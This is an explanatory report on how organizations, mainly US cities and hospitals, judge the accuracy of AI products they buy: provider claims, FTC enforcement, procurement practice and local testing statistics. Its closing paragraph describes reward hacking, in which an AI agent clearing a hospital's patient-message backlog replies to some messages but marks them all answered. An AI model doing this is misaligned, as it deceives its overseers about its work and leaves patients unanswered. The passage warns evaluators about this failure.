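Even an incomplete accuracy figure may be better than none. Erlei and colleagues tested this in an experiment based on the "market for lemons", an idea from economics. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"), they will pay only an average price, and the sellers of good products eventually leave the market.

The researchers recruited 330 people online. Each made 30 yes-or-no judgments about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each judgment, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons", were right 15 percent of the time. Participants found out immediately whether each answer was right and earned about ten cents for each correct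 one.

The pool of ten systems contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others, given partial disclosure, also saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which did well on an outside test but badly in use because of problems with their training data. A low score therefore always meant a lemon, but a high score only made it more likely that a system was good. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for someone who chooses a system at random.

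| Lemons in the pool of ten | Choosing among all ten systems | Choosing among those with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 percent of the time. With six lemons in the pool, delegating should therefore be worse than working alone without the scores, but better with them.

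Participants who saw the scores delegated about as often as those who didn't, but they chose better systems. Out of ten decisions, they got about 1.2 more right with three lemons in the pool and about 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, because three of the four systems with a high score were lemons. A provider's accuracy figure is likewise most useful when most products on the market are decent. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of avoiding lemons, because its lemons were wrong 85 percent of the time on a two-way question, which is much worse than a coin flip, and few real products are that bad.

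Participants without scores learned little from experience. They got feedback after every decision but kept overestimating the number of lemons when there were three and underestimating it when there were six or nine. Most organizations get slower and less complete feedback than this, so they can't count on daily use to correct a misleading figure from a provider's sales pitch.

Another 30 participants saw both the accuracy score and the quality of each system's training data. Nine of the ten systems in their pool were lemons, but they could identify the good one with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions, and on average they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had delegated everything. This gap implies that they were right only about half the time on the decisions they kept.

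Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident in their own judgment, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI despite the information, but the experiment did not test these explanations. Across all groups, people who were more familiar with a task delegated less, which fits the overconfidence explanation. General willingness to take risks did not predict delegation. Because these participants knew how accurate the system was, they may have relied on it too little without under-trusting it in the strict sense.

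The participants were crowd workers making ten-cent decisions, not procurement staff choosing software for a hospital or a city, and only 30 of them had full information. Procurement staff can also consult colleagues, and they choose a system for years rather than for one question at a time. The result is still a reason to doubt that better disclosure alone would lead organizations to rely on AI systems to the right degree.

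### Claims about AI-writing detectors, and what tests found

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found an accuracy of 53 percent. According to the FTC, the model behind the detector could classify only academic writing effectively, although Workado had told customers that the detector was developed using blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and did not build or train it itself, according to CyberScoop's report on the complaint. A buyer who asked who had tested the detector, and on what kind of text, would have had a good chance of discovering the problem.

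An accurate claim can mislead a buyer too, if the buyer and provider define an error differently. Two other companies that sell detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, claim that their products wrongly flag less than 1 percent of human writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tried both detectors on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before AI writing tools were common. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15 percent and GPTZero 9 percent. Some of these recent abstracts may have been written with AI, so the flags are not confirmed errors. But the rates varied widely by subject, and Pangram flagged 2 percent of recent abstracts in chemistry and 27 percent in theology.

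The researchers then had an AI model improve the prose of each abstract. After this editing, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. To the provider, these flags are correct because an AI model did reword the text, but they are false accusations at a university that allows students to polish their own work with AI. The provider's claim of "less than 1 percent false alarms" could be true, and such a university could still accuse a large share of the students who followed its rules.

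A false-alarm rate also leaves out the texts that a detector misses. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written versions through a program designed to disguise AI text, the detectors flagged about 4 percent of them or fewer. The study used published abstracts rather than student essays, and a single AI model did all the rewriting. The rates at a real university could therefore be much higher or lower, but the difference in what counts as an error would remain.

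A provider of legal research software might promise that its product never invents a citation. Even if that is true, the product could cite a real case that does not support the point it is cited for, and a lawyer who relied on the promise might not open the case to check.

### What the FTC does about false claims

The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order binds only Workado, but a buyer can hold any provider to the same standard by asking for the evidence behind a figure.

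The FTC's 2026 cases have mostly concerned claims about what a product did or how much money it would make, rather than how accurate it was. In March, Air AI, which sold its services to entrepreneurs and small businesses, agreed to a settlement with an $18 million judgment. The FTC had accused it mainly of false promises about earnings and refunds, and also of misrepresenting how well its products performed. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold an "AI-powered" advertising service that supposedly used conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists. Of the cases covered in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), only Workado's centered on an accuracy percentage.

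According to DiResta, the FTC has become less willing to restrict AI products for what they can do but still pursues false statements about them. In December 2025, for instance, it set aside an order that had stopped the company Rytr from offering an AI service for writing customer reviews. One of the original objections was that the service could produce reviews without regard for accuracy.

This approach may give providers one more reason to publish little. A provider risks a penalty if it advertises 98 percent accuracy and the figure is wrong, but it makes no testable claim if it only says that it measures accuracy. This is an inference from the cases, although providers in the FactSheet study did mention legal risk.

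In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement addressing error rates more directly. As DiResta explains, wrong outputs would not necessarily make a company's conduct deceptive, but misrepresenting how likely they are could. A company could not protect itself with a disclosure buried in its terms of service. The proposal also treats marketing as evidence of what AI companies have promised, according to *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

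The FTC's proposal mainly targets companies that steer their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. This objection is weaker against the part on error rates, because the FTC could usually compare an advertised error rate with a measured one without taking a side on a contested question.

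### Reading one claim closely

In one of the 39 FactSheets, the provider reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This is more than most of the others disclosed, and it may be perfectly true. Suppose the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions for a city. The city would still need to ask:

- What counts as a response? If the chatbot declines to answer 30 questions out of 100 and gets 63 of the other 70 right, its response accuracy is 90 percent, but it has correctly answered only 63 percent of the questions.
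- What counts as accurate, and who decided? An answer can be true but leave out the one condition that matters to the resident. The provider's staff, an outside expert and a second AI model might all grade it differently.
- Where did the test questions come from? Suppose the chatbot gets 97 percent of simple questions right and 62 percent of hard ones. On a test with 80 percent simple questions it scores 90 percent. In a city where half the questions are hard, it would score just under 80 percent.
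- Had the provider already used the same questions to improve the chatbot? If so, the score will probably be too high for new questions.
- How many questions were there? Nine right answers out of ten also make 90 percent.
- What were the wrong answers? The wrong opening hours for a library cost a resident a trip, while the wrong deadline for an appeal could cost someone their housing.
- Were the errors more common for some topics, languages or groups of residents?
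- How many questions does a resident usually ask? If each answer has a separate 10 percent chance of being wrong, a resident who asks five questions has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer.
- Which version did the provider test, and has it changed the underlying model since?
- How would the city's call center, or the search box on its website, have done on the same questions?

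A provider that kept proper records of its test should be able to answer most of these quickly. If it is worried about competitors, it may answer in a meeting but not in a public document. A provider that can't answer may still have a good product that it never tested carefully. The city would then have to treat the chatbot's accuracy as unknown and ask for trial access, so it can test the chatbot on its own residents' questions before signing.

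## What procurement officers check and what they take on trust

A city may be unable to test a chatbot on its own residents' questions before signing a contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use an AI system behind a provider's paywall. Three of the employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after the system had caused harm.

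The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves, so they depended on what they could buy. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and the sample leans toward large cities. Sixteen of the 19 employees worked in IT or innovation departments, so the study is better evidence of how reviewers see a purchase than of what police or parks staff think when they buy a tool without asking the reviewers.

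### From a need to a signed contract

Cities buy AI under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses. For a large purchase, a city usually publishes a request for proposals, scores the responses and negotiates a contract with the winner. In one city, ten evaluators gave each proposal 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three companies for live demonstrations.

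The table follows the purchase of a chatbot that answers residents' questions. The last column lists questions about reliability that someone could ask at each stage.

| Stage | What the city usually settles | What someone could ask about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Which problem the product should solve | How many wrong answers are acceptable, and on which topics? |
| Request for proposals | What bidders have to answer | Which test results must every bidder report? |
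| Scoring | Points for the team, the plan and the price | Does a bidder without test results lose points? |
| Demonstration | Which finalist looks best | Can staff type in their own hardest questions? |
| IT review | Security, ease of use, fit with existing software | How often is it wrong, and for whom? |
| Contract | Price, length, support, who pays for damage | What happens if it does worse here than in the provider's test? |
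| Council vote, in some cities | Whether to approve the contract | Who will check the answers after launch? |

In many of the cities, the IT review was the only review that applied to AI. Johnson and colleagues found that reviewers did not typically ask whether a system worked for its purpose, or whether it would still work on data unlike its training data. They attribute this to an assumption from ordinary software, that a product is "programmed correctly". The assumption is reasonable for a payroll program, which does the same arithmetic in every city, but a chatbot can run exactly as its maker intended and still give a resident the wrong deadline.

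### Who can say no

In one of the cities, every employee has to request an IT review before buying software. In another, departments such as the police have long chosen their own technology and don't have to consult IT.

Even a mandatory review has little effect if the reviewer can't stop the purchase. One IT director worked under a city council policy requiring an AI review, and turned a product down when the provider called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere couldn't reject products, and many purchases went ahead even though the provider hadn't met their city's standards.

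Some hospital systems have given a committee this power. *Avoiding Missteps*, a 2026 report from the American Hospital Association, describes a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health that has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. The committee also dropped the provider of an AI scribe, which drafts a clinician's notes from a recorded visit, because the company could not meet the committee's requirements on patient data. CommonSpirit has much more leverage than a small city does, because it has 150 hospitals and a provider loses a lot of business if it leaves.

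Procurement officers can influence the reliability of the AI their organization buys. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, they ideally decide how to evaluate bids and what goes into the contract, but can only influence the product requirements and the risk assessment. An officer who can't tell whether an accuracy figure is good can still insist that bidders lose points for omitting one.

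### Purchases that never reach a reviewer

Most cities let employees buy items below a set price with a government purchasing card. One city's procurement director explained that these thresholds "triage risk" by dollar value. That works for furniture, but a free chatbot that drafts letters about housing benefits can do as much harm as an expensive one. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the company behind it. That city's IT department often learned about small purchases only afterward.

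Donated software can bypass review in the same way. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how New Orleans police used software donated by the company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Because it was a donation, the agreement did not trigger a council debate, and council members did not know the partnership existed. The public found out in 2018. Cities can close this gap by requiring a contract and a description of the work for donations too, as one city in the interview study already does.

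A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves months, and a small city may get better terms than it could have won alone. But the city usually can't add its own terms, so it depends on how carefully the other government thought about errors.

According to Johnson and colleagues, providers increasingly add AI features to cities' existing software without telling staff. There may then be no purchase to review, and the feature stays on until somebody decides to remove it. Six of the 19 employees had struggled to switch off AI features in software their city depended on, and two had dealt with providers that refused to let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but giving up its email would have been harder.

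Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that health IT leaders at a meeting in Los Angeles said hospitals send new AI products to a committee, but not AI that switches on inside business software they already use.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the full competitive process. Interviews in seven cities can't establish how much is acquired this way, and the cities may not know. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

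### Whether staff believed the system or could not check it

The interviews suggest several reasons, besides staff trust, why a city might not check a system's accuracy. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

| Why the check was missing | Example from the interviews | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | A team buying a chatbot never considered that it might give incorrect information | A standard question in every request for proposals |
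| Lack of expertise | A privacy specialist's department asked for performance figures but could not tell which values were good | Outside advice, or agreed minimum values |
| Lack of time | Reviewers gave systems they judged low-risk only a quick look | More staff, or better sorting of risks |
| Lack of leverage | Providers refused to report accuracy for separate demographic groups | Buying jointly, or keeping a second bidder |
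| Lack of authority | Reviewers objected and the purchase went ahead | Power to refuse |
| Belief | Reviewers of ordinary software assume that it works as specified | Evidence of the system's errors |

The chatbot team comes closest to simple over-trust, though the term may not fit because the team had apparently formed no belief about the error rate. The employee said that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the provider. City staff learned much of what they knew about AI from sales representatives and their demonstrations, and providers shared basic information only when asked.

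Employees had mixed views of providers' honesty. Some praised "good vendors", such as a drone company that disclosed where its system was less accurate so the city could avoid using it there. But the researchers heard many more stories about companies that withheld information, and one chief information officer valued the city's own evaluations as a safeguard against selective reporting. Yet seven employees thought the provider should be responsible for monitoring and audits, while four had evaluated systems themselves. The study doesn't establish whether the seven trusted providers to report bad results or lacked the staff to do the work.

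In *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) wrote that procurement processes "rarely take performance and evaluation into account". They had interviewed 11 state and federal officials in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and later discussed a draft with 25 government leaders. They also found that managers' negative or limited views of AI kept agencies from using it, so some buyers were losing out by trusting it too little. Most interviewees were federal officials who already knew the technology, and Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, paid for the work. Autio and colleagues call the findings a starting point for discussion.

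Together, the two studies are good evidence that buyers often fail to check accuracy. They are much weaker evidence that buyers fail to check because they are confident in the systems, since neither study measured how accurate buyers thought the systems were.

### Contract terms that make later oversight possible

Under newer guidance, buyers should settle questions about reliability before they sign. The law firm Gowling WLG condenses the UK government's AI Playbook into a short list for procurement teams, who should collect evidence of testing, run an acceptance test under realistic conditions, and agree how to monitor the system and control updates. The firm suggests starting with a one-page description of the intended use, including the acceptable level of error.

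In the US, the GovAI Coalition offers a questionnaire for AI providers and a ready-made contract addendum. Providers often return the questionnaire without performance results. The addendum requires them to plan for and fix AI incidents and to give the government a way to monitor and audit the system. Most cities in the interview study planned to adopt only the parts of the addendum that seemed most important to them.

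Four contract terms matter especially for later oversight. The first is an acceptance test, which makes full payment, or the rest of the contract, depend on how the system performs on the buyer's own cases. This partly solves the paywall problem, since the city can sign first and still get out if the system fails the test. As with a promised accuracy figure, the contract has to specify how to measure performance and what counts as a pass. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, a review of research on health care AI, supports testing before commitment and warns that a mismatch between a tool and its setting can create unnecessary safety risks.

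With access to logs, a buyer can see what people asked, what the system answered and which version was running. Without logs, a city can't draw a random sample of answers to check, or find out what the chatbot told a resident who complains. Three of the interviewed employees had dealt with providers that refused to hand over data collected on the city's staff or residents. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22 percent were confident they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days.

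A chatbot's maker can replace the underlying model overnight, and the new one may make different mistakes. If the contract requires notice of model changes, the city can repeat the acceptance test before residents use the new version. The city also needs the right to delay the change, because otherwise the maker could switch models before the test is finished.

If the provider has a duty to report failures, the buyer can learn from other customers' experience. When the chatbot gives wrong appeal deadlines in one city, the provider may hear about it weeks before anyone notices in another. Without that duty, each city has to wait for its own residents to find the error.

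These terms cost money or bargaining power at signing and pay off mostly if the system disappoints, so a confident buyer has little reason to insist on them. Suppose an acceptance test would cost a city \$15,000 in staff time and delay, and would save it \$200,000 if the system turned out to be unfit. If the test always detects an unfit system, it is worth running when the chance of one is above

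$$\frac{15{,}000}{200{,}000} = 7.5\%.$$

A buyer who puts that chance at 2 percent values the test at \$4,000 and drops it. If the true chance is 20 percent, the test was worth \$40,000, and the buyer made a sensible decision based on a wrong belief. Dropping access to logs makes this worse because it removes the evidence that could correct the belief. Cities often don't renegotiate their contracts, so the negotiators' confidence can limit oversight for years.

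This account is an inference, because Johnson and colleagues did not measure whether confident buyers leave out more terms. Terms can be missing for other reasons. An employee who pays by card accepts the provider's standard terms, and a provider may refuse to change them even for a larger buyer. The people who negotiate a contract are often not the ones who will need the logs, since the IT or buying department usually monitors performance. One city had trouble reaching its provider and found that its contract allowed only five support calls. That clause does not show whether the city trusted the provider, bargained badly or failed to read it.

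All seven cities have their own contract templates for IT purchases. If the four terms were added to these templates, a confident buyer would have to argue for removing them. The templates would not affect card purchases or features added to old contracts, so those need a separate review.

### When the seller already runs the hospital's records

In This Week Health's podcast episode *Unsanctioned AI Risk, Governance, and the Path Forward with Dr. Holly Urban* (2026), the health IT commentator Bill Russell recalled a dinner at which a hospital's chief information officer said they were turning on all of Epic's AI tools by default because Epic was "a trusted vendor". Some clinicians at the table objected. The story is second-hand, and the episode's sponsor sells clinical information software, but it is an unusually direct example of trusting a company instead of checking its products.

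Many health system executives favor Epic, but that doesn't necessarily mean they think its AI is accurate. Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say* covers a 2026 survey of 112 leaders at health systems that use Epic, run by Redesign Health, a venture capital firm that looks for health care startups to back. Ninety-one percent had complete or significant confidence that Epic's planned AI would match the best outside products, and about half wanted an outside company to show a "significantly higher" return before they would choose it. However, a product can match its competitors and still have a high error rate. Seventy-four percent also named easy integration as a reason for how they buy, and a hospital could prefer Epic for that reason alone.

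*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzes answers from 2,174 hospitals in 2024 and compares those already using generative AI in their patient records with those planning to within a year. Among these two groups, hospitals with predictive AI from their record-software company were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be already using generative AI than those that got predictive AI only from other sources. Hospitals that applied three kinds of local evaluation to most of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be already using it than hospitals that applied one.

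This could be because trusting hospitals switch on what their main provider offers while careful ones wait. That wouldn't explain why hospitals that did no local evaluation were also slower to adopt than those that did one kind. A company that released its AI features earlier would also have more early users, whether or not they trusted it.

By 2025, hospitals were using AI from many companies. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 85 percent of hospitals with generative AI used some from outside companies, while 61 percent used some from their record-software company. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients, 77 percent got it only from the record-software company. But 83 percent of hospitals with a patient chatbot got it only from other sources, so default trust in the record-software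 company can't explain most hospitals' choice of chatbot.

A hospital has good reasons to review a known provider's features more lightly. It has already examined the company's security and agreed on how the company may use patient data. Other hospitals run the same features, so somebody may notice a serious fault early. The hospital also receives more new features than it can easily review. In Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘blistering’ pace*, an executive at Providence says Epic now produces more features for each quarterly update than it used to produce in 18 months. If a full review took 40 hours, reviewing 50 features would take one person about a year. The chief information officer of UW Medicine in Seattle said the organization lacks the resources to pilot everything. UW Health in Wisconsin keeps its most thorough review for features that are "truly net new" and fast-tracks those that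 resemble something it has already approved.

Hospitals differ in how quickly they introduce AI features. Parkview Health in Indiana switched on 18 of Epic's generative AI features for all its clinicians at once in October 2025, after limited pilots, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*. Diaz (2026) reports in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* that the Savannah health system planned to introduce those features gradually, with clinical oversight. Neither account includes error rates, so they don't show whether Parkview moved too fast or Memorial Health too slowly.

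A provider's good record is weak evidence that any one feature is accurate, as Epic's two sepsis models showed. Fast-tracking similar features has a similar weakness, because two tools that summarize patient records can fail in different ways. The AHA reports that a summarization tool at Intermountain Health turned a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A nurse would easily spot that error, but a wrong dose in an otherwise plausible summary is harder to notice.

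Hospitals can rely on one another to find faults only if some of them look and tell the rest. If each assumes that another has tested a feature, possibly none has. UW Medicine's chief information officer would like hospitals to evaluate new tools together, which would save time and remove the guesswork. Hospitals may also get less information from the companies themselves. In December 2025, US health officials proposed dropping the requirement for AI model cards from one of the certification rules for health record software, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*.

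A hospital could shorten the security and data parts of a review for a provider with a good record, since the answers are mostly the same from one feature to the next. It could then decide how closely to check accuracy based on the harm a mistake would do. A feature that drafts a message for a clinician to edit might need only a short trial. One that sends the message itself, or places an order, needs a test on the hospital's own cases, whoever made it. These decisions also go out of date quickly. An executive at Mass General Brigham said that a feature that falls short today could be good enough in three months, and a feature that passed its review could change just as much in that time.

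## Testing accuracy and failures on the organization's own cases

A hospital that turns on a feature that can message patients or place orders needs evidence from its own patients. It can get this through local evaluation, which means testing the system on the organization's own cases or data.

### What outside tests of Epic's models found

Tuttle and colleagues report that outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The best result matched Epic's highest figure, but in the worst case the model's score separated patients with sepsis from the rest no better than chance.

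Epic's range for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, was closer overall to what Wong and colleagues found, but the model scored within that range at only one of the four health systems they studied. It scored slightly lower at one and clearly higher at two. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally.

Epic's other models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and four others, including models that predict readmissions and missed appointments. The AUROCs were lower than Epic's own figures and varied widely between studies. Newer versions of several of these models should let hospitals adapt them to their own data. Each hospital will then be running a slightly different model, so any single figure from Epic will probably be less informative.

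### How to run a test

Suppose a hospital wants an AI feature to answer patients' messages about appointments and prescriptions without a nurse reading each answer first. Staff first draw a random sample of real messages, say 300 from the past three months. The AI provider's test messages may be easier than the hospital's own, and staff who pick messages by hand may leave out the garbled ones. A random sample will contain few of the rare, dangerous messages, such as a question about parking that mentions chest pain. The hospital can add a second batch of difficult messages, but it should score that batch separately because a combined error rate would not describe either batch.

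Next, somebody has to decide on the right answers before seeing the system's. Two nurses can each write down what a correct reply must include, and a physician can resolve any differences. If the nurses often disagree, the task may have no single right answer, and an accuracy figure will mean little.

Some questions have no definite answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. For a fifth of the questions, the correct verdict was "indeterminate", mostly because the record lacked the necessary data. A hospital that removed such cases from its own test would not find out whether the system returns "indeterminate" when it should.

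The hospital should write down the pass mark before anyone runs the system. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a purchase can easily persuade itself that whatever score the system gets, say 88 percent, is good enough. The pass mark might require that at most 21 of 300 replies contain an error that matters and that none give wrong advice about a medicine.

The test should use the same version, settings and patient data that staff will use after launch, but the replies should go to the testers instead of the patients. The Boston hospitals did something similar when they ran the sepsis model without sending alerts. Staff can run each message several times to see whether the answers agree, but 100 messages run three times are still a sample of 100, and Chatrath and colleagues warn against counting repeated runs as new cases.

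Finally, staff sort the errors by type and estimate what each one costs. In this invented example, two products answer the same 300 messages.

| Type of error | Cost of one error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong phone number or opening hours | \$10 | 14 | 3 |
| Needless instruction to call a nurse | \$20 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong advice about a medicine | \$5,000 | 0 | 2 |
| All errors | | 19 | 9 |
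| Total cost | | \$240 | \$10,110 |

Product B makes fewer than half as many errors as product A, but its errors cost about 40 times as much. Both products stay within the limit of 21 errors, but only product A meets the rule on medicines.

### How many cases are enough

Product A gave no wrong advice about medicines in 300 replies, but it may still do so occasionally. If 1 percent of its replies contained such an error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

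$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The hospital can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in $n$ outputs supports a rate below $3/n$. But at 10,000 replies a month, a rate just under 1 percent would still mean almost 100 with wrong advice. To support a rate below 0.1 percent, staff would have to check about 3,000 replies and find no wrong advice.

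Small pilots support much weaker conclusions. A team that finds 18 of 20 replies correct might report 90 percent accuracy, but the result is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 70 to 97 percent. This range is a Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct outputs among the $n$ that staff checked, and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

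$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The table shows how much a larger sample helps.

| Outputs checked | True accuracy, if 90% were correct | Highest plausible error rate, if none were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 14% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

The limit of 21 errors comes from the same kind of calculation. If the hospital needs at least 90 percent of replies to be correct, 270 correct out of 300 is not enough evidence, because a system with a true accuracy of 88 percent would score that well about one time in six. With 279 correct, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the true accuracy is above 90 percent. However, a system with a true accuracy of 92 percent, which meets the requirement, would fail this test about seven times in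 ten. A larger sample would reduce that risk.

These calculations require a random sample of separate cases. Ten messages from one patient are likely to share the same difficulties, so the hospital learns less from them than from ten messages from ten patients. The calculations also require graders to notice every error. If they notice only 80 percent, finding no errors in 300 replies supports an upper limit of about 1.25 percent on the error rate, rather than 1 percent.

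A large sample can still contain few of the cases that matter most. At the Boston hospitals' sepsis rate of 3.3 percent, 1,000 hospitalizations would include about 33 patients with sepsis. If the model flagged 20 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44 to 75 percent. A hospital can estimate this rate more precisely by selecting 200 past sepsis cases, and can use an ordinary random sample to count false alarms.

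### How many US hospitals test their models

A yearly survey by the American Hospital Association provides the main evidence on how common local evaluation is. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI, such as models that score a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models had been evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system.

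| Evaluation in 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3 percent of hospitals said they had evaluated no models for accuracy, assuming the "don't know" answers are part of the same total, as the survey notes suggest. Five times as many didn't know. The survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. That person may not know about evaluations, since hospitals named committees or department heads as accountable for them more often than IT staff. Even so, test results that the chief information officer doesn't know about are unlikely to affect how the IT department sets thresholds or tracks performance.

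A study by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61 percent of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. The study used the 2023 survey and appears to have counted only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models, which would explain most of the apparent conflict with the figures above. By that standard, Chang and colleagues found 63 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias in 2023, compared with 80 and 73 percent when counting hospitals that had evaluated at least a few models. The remaining two-point difference in accuracy could come from how the researchers weighted the answers or handled missing ones. Everson and colleagues also used the stricter definition, so it is common in this research.

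Testing increased quickly under the stricter definition, which counts only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals meeting it rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias.

Independent hospitals tested their models the least. In 2024, 41 percent of them had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 31 percent for bias, compared with 76 and 62 percent of hospitals in larger systems. Part of that gap may come from the question, which let hospitals count tests that their health system had run on patients elsewhere. Rates were also low at government-owned hospitals (53 and 43 percent) and at hospitals that didn't use the leading brand of medical record software (52 and 45 percent).

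Money and expertise probably explain much of this. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test, according to Healthcare Dive. Beliefs may also matter. Hospitals were most likely to test if they used models to predict risks for inpatients, and less likely if they used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may see those uses as lower risk, although the survey didn't cover this. Billing is also the fastest-growing use of predictive AI. The share of AI-using hospitals that used it for billing rose from 36 to 61 percent in a year.

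The survey doesn't show how good the tests were. A hospital that checked 20 cases could give the same answer as one that checked 20,000, and neither had to report what it found or whether it changed anything as a result. The questions also cover only predictive models, and Richwine and colleagues found that generative AI has since become more common than predictive AI in US hospitals.

A smaller survey, UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), covers AI tools from outside companies more broadly and reports that 92 percent of the organizations in it evaluate such tools before deployment. UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh, ran the survey with the research firm KLAS. The survey included 25 executives, so 92 percent is 23 of them. Even if they were a random sample of health systems, the true share could be anywhere from 75 to 98 percent.

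Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* lists a wide range of testing methods, including formal test cases with the provider, limited pilots, trials in a separate copy of the hospital's software, and comparisons with people doing the same work. Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing outside AI, so at least 12 of those who evaluate tools do it without one. Some said testing was difficult when the AI was part of a provider's larger platform, or when they couldn't run it on their own data. UPMC built its own testing platform and promotes it alongside the results, so it benefits if other hospitals think their testing is inadequate. Still, the answers are consistent with the national survey, in which nearly everyone who knew whether their organization tests AI said it does some testing.

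### Failures that a search for wrong facts will miss

Staff can only count the errors they look for. With language models, they probably look first for invented facts, which have got lawyers into trouble in court. An AI agent can also make a task look finished when it isn't. Researchers call this reward hacking, or satisfying the measure of success without doing the work. For example, an agent told to clear a hospital's backlog of patient messages could reply to some and mark them all as answered. The backlog would appear to be cleared, and a nurse who checked the replies might find nothing wrong with them.

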